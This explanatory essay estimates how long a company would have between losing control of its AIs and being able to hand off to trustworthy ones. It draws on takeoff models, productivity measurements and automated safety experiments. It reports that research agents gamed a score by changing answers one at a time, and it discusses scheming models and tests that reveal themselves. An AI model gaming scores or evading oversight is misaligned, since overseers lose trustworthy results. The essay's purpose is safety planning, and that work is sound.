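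### The part that doesn't speed up

Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, describes what happens when only part of a job gets faster. If a share *p* of the work has to go at human pace and AIs do the rest *k* times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*).

With *p* at 5% and *k* at 500, the overall speed-up is about 19. Twenty-five years of work then takes about 16 months, including 15 months for the slow 5%. Infinitely fast AIs would shorten this by less than three weeks. If the slow share is 1%, the same work takes about 3.6 months.

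The table gives the time in months for three workloads when AIs do everything outside the slow share 500 times as fast as people.

| Slow share | 5 years of work | 25 years | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 1% | 0.7 | 3.6 | 18 |
| 5% | 3.1 | 15.6 | 78 |
| 10% | 6.1 | 30.5 | 153 |

Fitting 25 years of work into three months requires a slow share below about 0.8%, and fitting 125 years requires a slow share of zero. The law assumes that the slow part has a fixed size and can't overlap with the rest. AIs would finish sooner if they found a way to do without a slow step, or worked on something else while they waited.

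Long experiments are one likely source of delay. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on something for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see the failure reliably. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. If each experiment takes a week and its result determines the next one, twenty experiments take twenty weeks, however fast the AIs think. Chen and colleagues suggest training AIs to predict which experiments are worth running. This would reduce the number of experiments but not the time each one takes.

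Chips could be another limit. If 100,000 AIs share the chips that 1,000 people used for experiments, each has a hundredth as much to experiment with. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and other work outside final training runs. It also reports that attempts to measure how far extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power have been inconclusive. Redwood expects the tax to fall as AI labour becomes abundant, but Chen and colleagues' worry about slow feedback suggests the opposite. Both could be right about different parts of the work.

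People's understanding might be the slowest part. To check the AIs' work properly, they would have to read it, learn the new techniques and build new intuitions. According to the reconstruction, this is roughly as hard as doing the work. Its guess is that methods such as having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge might allow a tenfold speed-up, but not a hundredfold. At ten times human speed, 25 years of work takes two and a half years. So far the problem is milder. Wen and colleagues spent much less time understanding and verifying their agents' ideas than they would have spent coming up with them, though they expect the ideas to be harder to understand and verify if developers reward AIs only for results.

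Institutions also add delays. Suppose the invented company goes through ten generations of models, and its board and a government agency together take two weeks to approve each one. The approvals alone take twenty weeks, which is nearly all of the five months it has.

The largest speed-up estimates assume that a company lets AIs carry on without anyone checking them, which would remove most of the human delays. But during the window the company doesn't yet have AIs that deserve this trust, so an estimate of 500 is of little use for predicting how long the window will last. The tenfold guess is more relevant, at least for work that people insist on understanding.

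### What researchers have measured

Most measurements from 2025 and 2026 cover people working with AI, and the results depend heavily on what researchers count. The largest numbers come from counting code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a poll, Anthropic staff estimated their own productivity gain at about fourfold.

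METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April. A researcher who uses AI to build a dashboard in a fraction of the usual time gains a lot of speed but little value if the project didn't need one. The median respondent reported a 3x gain in speed, while the medians for three questions about value were between 1.4x and 2x. On one of those questions, respondents put their gain at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027.

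These are still people's opinions of their own work. Only about 2% of the people METR cold-emailed replied. METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew that developers in its early 2025 trial had overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points.

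That trial compared the time experienced open-source developers took with and without AI. Feedbagel's *METR Adjusts Developer Productivity Experiment Design Due to Unreliable AI Impact Data* quotes METR as finding that AI made them 20% slower. A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, and the raw results suggested that developers who returned from the first trial were 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster. In February, METR (2026) called this data unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably removed some of the people who gained most from it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not properly time developers who ran several agents at once. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier.

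AIs working alone have looked weaker on at least one research task. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made the training 33 times faster. In August, The Decoder reported METR's estimate that each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March, and their contributions were small. Contestants had already optimised that record heavily, so it was hard to improve on.

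Cunningham and colleagues used reported gains of this kind to estimate roughly how the productivity of AI research rises with capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. Since coding agents appeared, each extra point has raised productivity by about 9%. In their model, AI progress would keep accelerating without additional people or chips if that figure reached 15%, and they see signs that it has been rising. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AIs' judgement about experiments with that of human experts, also models how slow work left to people could limit this acceleration. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress in the model can sustain itself only under fairly optimistic assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the spending.

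None of these studies supports a value of *k* anywhere near 100. They also measured AIs that people still directed, at a time when AIs were improving quickly, so they don't show what a later system could do by itself. Forecasters in a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave only an 18% chance that AI would compress six years of progress into two (a threefold speed-up), even assuming that it already outperformed people on month-long research projects.

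### Speed-ups in safety research

Two experiments measured safety research directly. Wen and colleagues studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, a small-scale version of people supervising AIs smarter than themselves. On their scale, a method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have after learning from the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and costing about $18,000.

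This is hard to turn into a speed-up because the people never reached 0.97, and nobody knows how long they would have needed. The result also depended on the setting. The agents' best idea also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another good one failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading ideas on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise, though they suspect they had not applied it well. The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. For example, they worked out which answers were correct by changing one at a time and watching the score.

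In the second experiment, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known faults in small models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to users who try to get around safety rules. Teams of five agents proposed training methods, tested each for about half an hour on a single chip, and compared scores. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience and up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average.

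The people could not test and revise their ideas, though, and the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, so the study doesn't directly compare their speed. Six hours instead of eight would not be a large speed-up anyway. The difference in cost is larger, at about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not affect how well they did.

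The whole strategy relies on a weaker AI making its successor safer, and the same study tested something close to this. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. On an automated audit of the ten faults, the resulting model scored 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. That is impressive for 60 hours of work, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was working directly to raise the audit score. The study didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

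The size of the tax depends on whether AI helps safety research more than it helps capability research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies ask their staff about productivity gains and compare the safety teams with the teams that train new models. Suppose safety work and capability work would each take people a year. If AI doubles the speed of safety work and quadruples the speed of capability work, they take six months and three months, so the tax, measured in time, rises from 100% to 200%.

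### Work that nobody can score

In all the safety experiments, the agents could use a numerical score to see whether they were getting closer to the goal. Chen and colleagues chose their ten faults partly because public tests for them already existed, and they warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good measures for AIs to aim at.

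Much of the work in the window has no such number. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at AISI (2026) describe tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One such task is deciding whether an honesty test on today's model is evidence of how a much more capable one will behave. Another is combining hundreds of results into a single estimate of the chance that the next model is scheming. The researchers argue that automated research could get such tasks badly wrong even if none of the AIs is scheming.

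Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, that chance could be as high as one in five. AIs with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions, and they can produce far more papers than people can compare.

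Bowkis and colleagues also expect AIs' errors to be harder to spot than human ones, because training that rewards AIs for work people approve of removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Some of the remaining mistakes may be ones no reviewer would think to look for, such as a test file name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose errors like these, but in alignment the later experiment could be the release of a misaligned AI.

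This affects *W* as well as *k*. If AIs do a year of conceptual research in a week but make a mistake at the start that nobody notices, the company has a year's worth of results it can't rely on and may believe the work is done. Counting papers or experiments per week would still show a fiftyfold speed-up.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AIs on research that people have completed but the AIs have never seen. The AIs would continue a project from its partway notes and meeting records, and researchers could then compare their conclusions with the human team's. This test would give the first real estimate of *k* for conceptual work, though only for questions that people have answered.

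## How long would the window last in a sudden or software-only takeoff?

If AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it in days or weeks, the invented company would have almost no time for this kind of work. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) describes two earlier writers who took that possibility seriously. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, predicted an intelligence explosion, a burst of progress in which AI keeps improving AI. He thought it could last "months or years, or days or seconds". A year later the philosopher Nick Bostrom was unsure how long AI would take to get from human level to superintelligence, but found days or weeks plausible.

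Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as the effort that goes into improving a system divided by how hard the system is to improve. The effort grows slowly while people supply it. Once the system supplies most of it, every improvement adds to the effort available for the next one, and progress accelerates unless the difficulty rises just as quickly. Yudkowsky argued from human evolution, chess programs and economic growth that difficulty need not rise so quickly. For example, humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, but only humans build rockets, so a fairly small change in design can apparently make a very large difference to ability.

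This explains why progress might speed up, but not how long it would take, because a loop that takes ten years per round can accelerate too. A takeoff of days also requires assuming that each round of improvement takes hours, including any experiments and retraining.

A newer argument is that a different kind of AI could cause a jump. Current systems need far more data than people do, and they mostly stop learning when their training ends. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, considers these the two most plausible limits of current methods. In the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he suggests that if powerful AI arrives late, takeoff should be extremely fast, because developers would have accumulated vast computing power by then and the first methods to succeed would probably use it inefficiently.

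Suppose the first version of a new method needs a whole data centre to run ten human-level AIs. If someone then makes the method a thousand times more efficient, the same data centre can run ten thousand of them without new chips. An improvement that large is plausible when a method is a month old, but much less so after thousands of people have spent years refining it.

Kokotajlo offers this as a hunch. He also says deep learning has overcome one supposed limitation after another for ten years, which suggests that AI may get very far without a new method. But he expects such changes of method to come soon after AIs start to speed up research dramatically, so a jump could still happen in the middle of a more gradual takeoff.

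### A takeoff with almost no intermediate systems

The strategy relies on AIs that can help make a trustworthy successor and that still accept correction. If the invented company's AIs go from ordinary research assistants to far beyond human ability in ten days, the company has such AIs for ten days at most. At 30 times human speed, they could do about ten months of thinking in that time. But they couldn't finish a two-week experiment, and the staff would have only those few days to decide whether to believe the AIs' conclusions.

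The company's earlier safety tests would also be weak evidence about a system that works differently. Its AI would pass both the maximum controllable capability and the minimum handoff capability in effectively one step.

The window could still last a long time, because if the new system accepted correction, the company could stop there and spend months checking it. But the company would have had to make the system accept correction without ever having seen one like it, and it would get only one attempt. In a sudden takeoff, whether a correction method works at all on an unfamiliar and vastly superhuman AI matters more than how many months it lasts.

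### The software feedback loop

A software-only takeoff has intermediate systems, though perhaps not for long. It works like this:

1. A company's AIs become good enough to do its AI research.
2. The company runs many copies of them, which look for better algorithms, training methods and data, and test their ideas on its chips.
3. The company builds the improvements into its AIs, so the same chips now run better AIs or more of them.
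4. These AIs get more research done each month than the previous ones did, and the process returns to step 2.

Each round also makes the next one harder, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger. Researchers measure this with a returns parameter, *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This *r* is unrelated to the one used earlier for the reserve of lead time. Software has doubled when the improvements are worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips.

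In the simplest version of the loop, research labour is the only input, and doubling the software doubles the labour. Suppose *r* is 2 and the first doubling of software takes four months. The second doubling needs 1.41 times as much effort as the first, but the workforce is now twice as large, so it takes only 2.8 months. The third takes two, and the first five together take about 11 months.

If *r* is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much effort as the one before, but the workforce only doubles, so each doubling takes twice as long. The first takes four months, the second eight and the third 16, and the first five together take more than ten years. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes four months.

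Real research would respond less sharply, because large teams duplicate each other's work and the AIs have to share the chips they use for experiments. Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a second parameter, here called *d*, which is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the parallel workforce doubles. Then

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*d*(1/*r* − 1)).

They put *d* at about 0.3. The table shows how many months five doublings take if the first takes four.

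| Returns *r* | Labour only (*d* = 1) | With *d* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 16 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 124 | 32 |

With the lower value of *d*, *r* = 1 is still the threshold between speeding up and slowing down, but the loop changes speed much more gradually. Its starting speed therefore matters a great deal for a window that might cover only the first few rounds.

### Is *r* above 1?

Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that AI progress could plausibly keep accelerating once AIs had fully automated AI research. They relied heavily on estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) of how much software improved as the number of researchers grew. Davidson and Houlden extend this work. They think the best data come from an analysis of computer vision by the research group Epoch AI, in which training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times whenever the number of researchers doubled.

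They then adjust this figure, because computer vision in past years differs from a future company whose AIs do all the research:

- More efficient training also allows more capable AIs, which are worth more than extra copies. This doubles the estimate to 2.8.
- Developers also improve AIs after the main training, for example by fine-tuning them or giving them better tools. This raises it to about 4.
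- Past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments, and in a software-only takeoff the AIs would not. This lowers it to about 3.
- Past researchers could also look for easy improvements at each new scale of hardware. With the scale fixed, the estimate falls to 1.7.
- Returns probably get worse as software improves, which leaves a final estimate of 1.2.

The result is only just above 1, and several of the adjustments behind it are larger than that margin. If the first adjustment had multiplied the estimate by 1.6 instead of 2, the result would have been below 1. Davidson and Houlden therefore use a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6, and put the chance that progress accelerates at about 60%. As a check, they also estimate *r* by counting only improvements that let AIs run on less compute, which avoids guessing how many copies a gain in capability is worth. That gives an *r* between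 1 and 2.

### How far and how fast the loop could go

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation when AIs can replace every human researcher at a company. They assume that 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each person, which multiplies research labour by 900. Three parameters besides *d* determine what happens next.

**The initial speed-up** is how much faster software improves as soon as the company starts using these AIs. In one survey that Davidson and Houlden cite, five AI researchers guessed that overall progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast. Other methods imply that software progress would be 10 to 28 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden deliberately choose a lower estimate, with a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32.

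**The returns parameter** *r* determines whether the pace then rises or falls.

**The distance to the limits of software** is how much more efficient AI could become before no further improvement was possible. They estimate 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Two to six of these would make training as efficient as human learning over a lifetime. The other four to ten would come from improving on human learning, for instance with better teaching material, algorithms that biology cannot use, and closer coordination between copies. Computing power and software improvements behind the leading AIs have lately combined to give about tenfold growth a year, so the range corresponds to 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace. In the simulation, *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit.

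Because nobody knows the true values, Davidson and Houlden use a Monte Carlo method. They draw values at random from the ranges, run the simulation, and repeat this many times. The share of runs with a given outcome is their estimate of its probability.

| Progress, in years at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

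They advise taking at most one significant figure seriously, which makes the first column about 60% and 20%. For scale, three years passed between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, and another three between ChatGPT and OpenAI's o3 model. The results hardly change when the simulation includes the time it takes to train each new generation. In a version where AIs gradually speed up research before fully automating it, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%, probably because this version uses more favourable values for *r* and the limits.

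A critic objected that the forecast's range of uncertainty about the limits is far too narrow. For example, Davidson and Houlden suppose that basic improvements to the brain's learning algorithm could make it 3 to 30 times as efficient. The critic asked why the figure couldn't be 300 or three million, since the known laws of physics barely constrain it, and worried that readers would mistake a formal model for strong evidence.

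Davidson agreed that the real uncertainty is much wider than the simulated one, and that a wider range would make very dramatic outcomes more likely. He still thought the estimate was somewhat informative, because ten orders of magnitude is a lot compared with the gains measured so far, which are not much more than a hundredfold at a fixed level of ability. But he conceded that this comparison is weaker than it looks, since there may be more room to improve the best AIs than to achieve old abilities more efficiently.

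He then reran the simulation with room for up to 16 orders of magnitude beyond human learning, instead of 10. The chance of ten years' progress within one year rose by about ten percentage points, but the chance of three years' progress barely changed. So the dispute probably matters much less for the window than for what follows. If the gap between losing control and being ready for a handoff is one or two years of progress, the company crosses it long before nearing any limit.

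The initial speed-up matters more. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to computing power. Their simulation holds computing power fixed, so software that improves eight times as fast makes overall progress only four times as fast. With every parameter at its median, their equations give about 2.7 months for the first year's worth of progress and a little over seven months for three years' worth. With an initial speed-up of 2, the first year's worth takes nearly 11 months, and with 32 it takes about three weeks.

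These figures include no time for pausing the loop to understand what is happening, make the AIs safe or assess legal risks, so they cover only the *g*/*s* part of the window's length.

### *AI 2027* and later forecasts

The best-known detailed scenario of such a takeoff is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It depicts AI going from fully automating coding to superintelligence in less than a year, during 2027. This is on the fast side of Davidson and Houlden's range. Their rough calculation gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the one *AI 2027*'s forecasters considered typical.

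*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with actual events. Measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to 75%. If everything continued at 65%, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029, and the fictional company would have about 18 months instead of 12.

The group had meanwhile built a new model that relies less on how efficient software becomes and more on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking the right experiments and learning from them. The model has three stages. First AIs automate coding, then they match the best human researchers' taste, and finally they improve themselves without human help. After the first stage, getting better at coding helps less and less because the AIs are waiting for experiments to run, but better taste gets more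 out of each experiment.

With the typical values in the December 2025 version, taste alone does not produce an accelerating loop. Each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research takes 20% longer than the one before, whereas in the model behind *AI 2027* it took about 30% less time. But the uncertainty is large, and the doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year at 30%, and within three years at 60%. He defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best people at nearly every mental task by twice as much as they exceed the typical professional. A company could be ready for a handoff well before that, so these figures are closer to an upper bound on the length of the crossing than to an estimate of it.

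Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made the model more realistic in August by simulating the training runs that turn better software into better AIs. This made predicted takeoffs somewhat slower and very fast ones less likely. Halstead also suspected that real research has more sequential steps than any such model includes. According to the AI Futures Project, he therefore assumed in a quarter of his simulations that going from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at virtually everything would take at least six months.

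The forecasts changed again in November, after METR found that Anthropic was improving its AIs about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of reaching that figure by November had been less than 4% in the most aggressive version of their model. The speedup was also five months ahead of *AI 2027*, though most other measures had lagged behind that scenario.

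All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI development. At that point, a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human team without AI. The forecasters' simple extrapolations give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When they restrict the full model to match METR's estimate, the median is February 2027, but it moves later when they also match an estimate for May 2026.

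Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%, depending on the forecaster. Such an AI would at least match top human experts at virtually every task, which is close to the capability Redwood Research requires of the first AIs in a handoff. If a company's last human researchers stop being useful in 2027 and its AIs become capable enough for a handoff later that year, the gap would be months at most. Lifland and colleagues do not think companies are on track to align a superhuman AI researcher by then, and they call for an industry-wide pause or at least a much slower pace.

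The group revised its forecasts so much in three months that they are not a precise guide to how long the window would last. But the revision came from evidence about a real company, and the model had predicted too little acceleration.

That evidence also has problems. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models. The evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far it applies to the messier work that a handoff requires.

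### Could limited computing power slow the loop?

The main objection to a fast software-only takeoff is that the same shortage of chips for experiments that could delay safety research would also delay capability research. A company with a million brilliant AIs might have most of them waiting for chips to run their experiments.

How much this matters depends on how easily more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Suppose labour and experiments are equally important, and progress depends on the square root of their product. Then multiplying labour alone by 900 makes progress 30 times as fast, and adding still more labour always helps. Davidson and Houlden use a formula of this kind, which gives a speed-up of about 15 after allowing for duplicated work.

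If thinking and experiments are harder to substitute for each other, extra labour speeds up progress much less. For example, if progress depends on their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller number, the same 900-fold increase in labour doesn't quite double the pace, and even unlimited labour could never more than double it. Davidson and Houlden call their choice of formula an important assumption. Most of the disagreement about computing power is over this choice, because nobody has observed research with 900 times the usual labour and the same number of chips.

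Some evidence suggests that researchers can get around a shortage of computing power. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought that a tenfold cut in their computing power would slow them down by only 40%. If progress were strictly limited by experiments, the cut would slow them by 90%. AIs could also run smaller experiments, choose them better, find bugs before starting, or shift to research that needs more thinking and fewer chips. But the interviewees were imagining a moderate cut to a familiar way of working. A company whose AIs do 900 times the research would be much further from anything they know.

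Anthropic's recent progress is a less hypothetical case. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra works out how much faster its researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace:

1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, and growth in computing power is another. To double the whole, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
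2. Labour is only one of the things that improve algorithms, and experiments are another. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour still. This brings the figure to around 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from the company's internal models, which is surprisingly close to the tenfold speed-up Cotra describes. Cotra stresses that a tenfold speed-up is like each researcher living through ten days for every day outside, rather than having ten times as many colleagues.

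If Cotra's reasoning is right, researchers who work ten times as fast only double the pace of AI progress, because a shortage of experiments limits most of the benefit. By the same arithmetic, if half of progress comes from software, researchers would have to work about 25 times as fast to triple the overall pace and about 360 times as fast to raise it tenfold, and faster still once the easy ideas run out. This is evidence against the fastest forecasts, but not against acceleration itself. Cotra still thinks a naive extrapolation of the current trend leads to superintelligence within a year.

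Limited computing power may also stop the loop early. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025) doubt that a software-only explosion would continue beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. According to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, limits on how much research AIs can do in parallel could also delay a technological singularity, even after AIs have automated research.

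Even a short explosion could take the company through the whole window, though. One order of magnitude is roughly one year of overall progress at the recent pace, enough to cross a one-year gap. If the loop then fizzled out, the company would have AIs that were beyond its control but capable enough for a handoff, and it would have more time to check them. If the gap were two years of progress and the loop fizzled out after one, the company would have AIs too capable to control but not capable enough for a handoff, and its window would stay open until more chips arrived.

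### From speeds to lengths

If the gap is one year of progress at the recent speed, crossing it takes four months at three times that speed, about five weeks at ten times, and 12 days at 30 times, which is close to a sudden takeoff. Davidson and Houlden think an average of three times over a whole year could easily happen and ten times is possible, but they don't expect 30 times without a fundamentally new approach to AI.

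The time needed for checking does not shrink at the same rate. METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing took a small team 11 weeks, during which it interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. The assessment did not cover whether anyone could trust Anthropic's AIs with the future, which is surely harder to establish, but 11 weeks gives a rough idea of how long a serious outside check takes at present.

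| Speed of progress | Crossing a one-year gap | With 11 weeks of checking | Share spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 months | 6.5 months | 39% |
| 4 times | 3 months | 5.5 months | 46% |
| 10 times | 1.2 months | 3.7 months | 68% |
| 30 times | 0.4 months | 2.9 months | 86% |

So a tenfold speed-up does not turn a window of a year into one of five weeks unless the company skips the checks.

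The company could check its AIs while it keeps improving them, but then the results may arrive too late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. METR agreed with Anthropic that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If AI progress were three times as fast as it has been recently, 16 weeks would bring 11 months' worth of progress, and if it were ten times as fast, three years' worth. By then the company would have replaced the models several times. Its own staff can work faster than outsiders, and AIs can help them, but people still have to understand the results before acting on them.

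Training time causes a similar problem. If the company needs two months to train each generation and progress runs at three times the recent speed, each new model is half a year's progress ahead of the last. The company can then examine one model halfway across a one-year gap. At ten times the speed, a new model would be 20 months ahead, so the company would cross the whole gap in a single step and have no intermediate system to learn from, much as in a sudden takeoff. Davidson and Houlden assume that developers would use some of their software gains to shorten training runs, halving the length of a run each time the pace doubles. That keeps the steps small but leaves less time to examine each model before the next one is ready.

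Rivals make it harder to stop and check. Suppose that when the company pauses, a rival is six months behind at the recent pace of progress. If the rival's own AIs have made it three times as fast, it would catch up in two months. At ten times as fast, it would catch up in 18 days. In both cases, the rival would overtake the company before an 11-week check was finished.

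## How long would it last if takeoff is slow or deliberately slowed?

An 11-week check is much more useful if the AIs it covers are still the company's best when the results arrive, which requires slow progress. Progress might be slow because AI research has to wait for chips, factories and power stations, or because governments and companies deliberately hold it back. Either would lengthen the time it takes to get from the maximum controllable capability to the minimum handoff capability, but a deliberate slowdown also lets people choose where to spend the extra time.

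### What Christiano's test measures

Christiano's test requires a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, roughly the usual rate, doubling takes 23 years. Christiano expected somewhat weaker AI, which could raise growth to perhaps 50% a year, to arrive years before AI powerful enough to double output in a year.

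A takeoff can pass this test and still surprise most people. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* treats AI as a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. The table applies this to a case where, each year, AI output triples and human output grows by 3%.

| Years until AI output equals human output | AI output as a share of human output | Growth of total output over the next year |
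|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 6% |
| 3 | 4% | 11% |
| 2 | 12% | 24% |
| 1 | 34% | 53% |
| 0 | 100% | 102% |

This takeoff counts as slow because output more than doubles over the first four years, before it first doubles within a single year. But AI accounts for about 1% of output at the start of those four years. If AI output grew tenfold every year instead, the economy would grow by only about a quarter in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would not count as slow.

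The window depends on what AIs can do inside a company, which may have little to do with world output at the time. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, an older forecast, predicts that AI will automate AI research before it automates the wider economy. So when AI can readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, it should already be able to do more than 20% of AI research. The forecast gives about a 50% chance that AI then goes from 20% to all of the world's cognitive tasks in under three years. It gives about a 30% chance that AI goes from 20% to all of AI research in under three years, counting from the earlier date when AI can do 20% of that research.

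So an economically slow takeoff can coexist with very fast progress in a laboratory. Suppose the invented company loses direct control two years before AI output matches human output, when the world economy is growing at 24% a year. If its AIs improve at three times the recent pace, the company crosses in four months a gap that would take a year at the recent pace. World output grows by about 7% in those four months, and economists looking back would still call the takeoff slow.

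Forecasts of ability are more relevant to the window than forecasts of output, but no more precise. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to do nine tenths of knowledge-work jobs to clearly outthinking the greatest human minds in nine tenths of fields. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than a year, 50% less than four years, and 75% less than ten. A company might be able to make the handoff early in that period, since the first AIs to take over only need to match the best experts.

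### Waiting for chips

If takeoff is naturally slow, it will probably be because better software isn't enough and AI has to improve the supply of chips too. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two feedback loops that could follow the software loop. In the chip technology loop, AIs do the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that existing factories make better chips. These chips run more capable AIs, which design still better chips. In the chip production loop, AIs and robots also do the physical work, from mining raw materials to building and running the factories, which increases the number of chips.

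Each loop has a built-in delay. Training a leading model takes about three months, although developers can improve a finished model faster. A factory can start making newly designed chips within weeks, but making enough to matter takes much longer. Based on the growth of Nvidia's AI chip revenue, Davidson and colleagues estimate that it takes about 12 months to produce as many AI chips as already exist. Building new factories takes years.

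| What AIs automate | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months | 50% |
| Software and chip technology | About a year | 75% |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Years | 90% |

These are rough guesses, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The slower loops are more likely to accelerate because their returns look better. In the past, doubling all inputs to hardware research led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. In production, doubling the number of robots at least doubles the number they can build, as long as raw materials last.

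To turn these delays into the length of a crossing, one needs to know what a year of progress consists of. Davidson and colleagues measure it in effective computing power, which is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Its recent tenfold growth per year combines 4.2-fold growth in computing power with roughly threefold growth in software efficiency. A one-year gap is then a tenfold increase, however it comes about:

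| What still improves | Time to cross a one-year gap |
|---|---|
| Computing power and software, both at the recent pace | 1 year |
| Computing power only, at the recent pace | 1.6 years |
| Software only, at the recent pace | 2.1 years |
| Only the number of chips, doubling every year | 3.3 years |
| Only the number of chips, doubling every two years | 6.6 years |

If either hardware or software stops improving, progress continues at roughly half its recent speed, so a gap that would have taken one year takes about two. A window of three years or more requires software to stall completely while chips accumulate no faster than they do now.

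Davidson and colleagues find three scenarios fairly plausible. In the gradual one, software and chip technology together aren't enough to make progress accelerate, so all three loops have to run. They start at about the pace of 2020 to 2024. A company with a one-year gap would then have about a year to cross it, longer than a software-only takeoff would allow. Progress later speeds up until effective computing power doubles within months or less, so a company that loses control late would have a much shorter crossing than one that loses it early.

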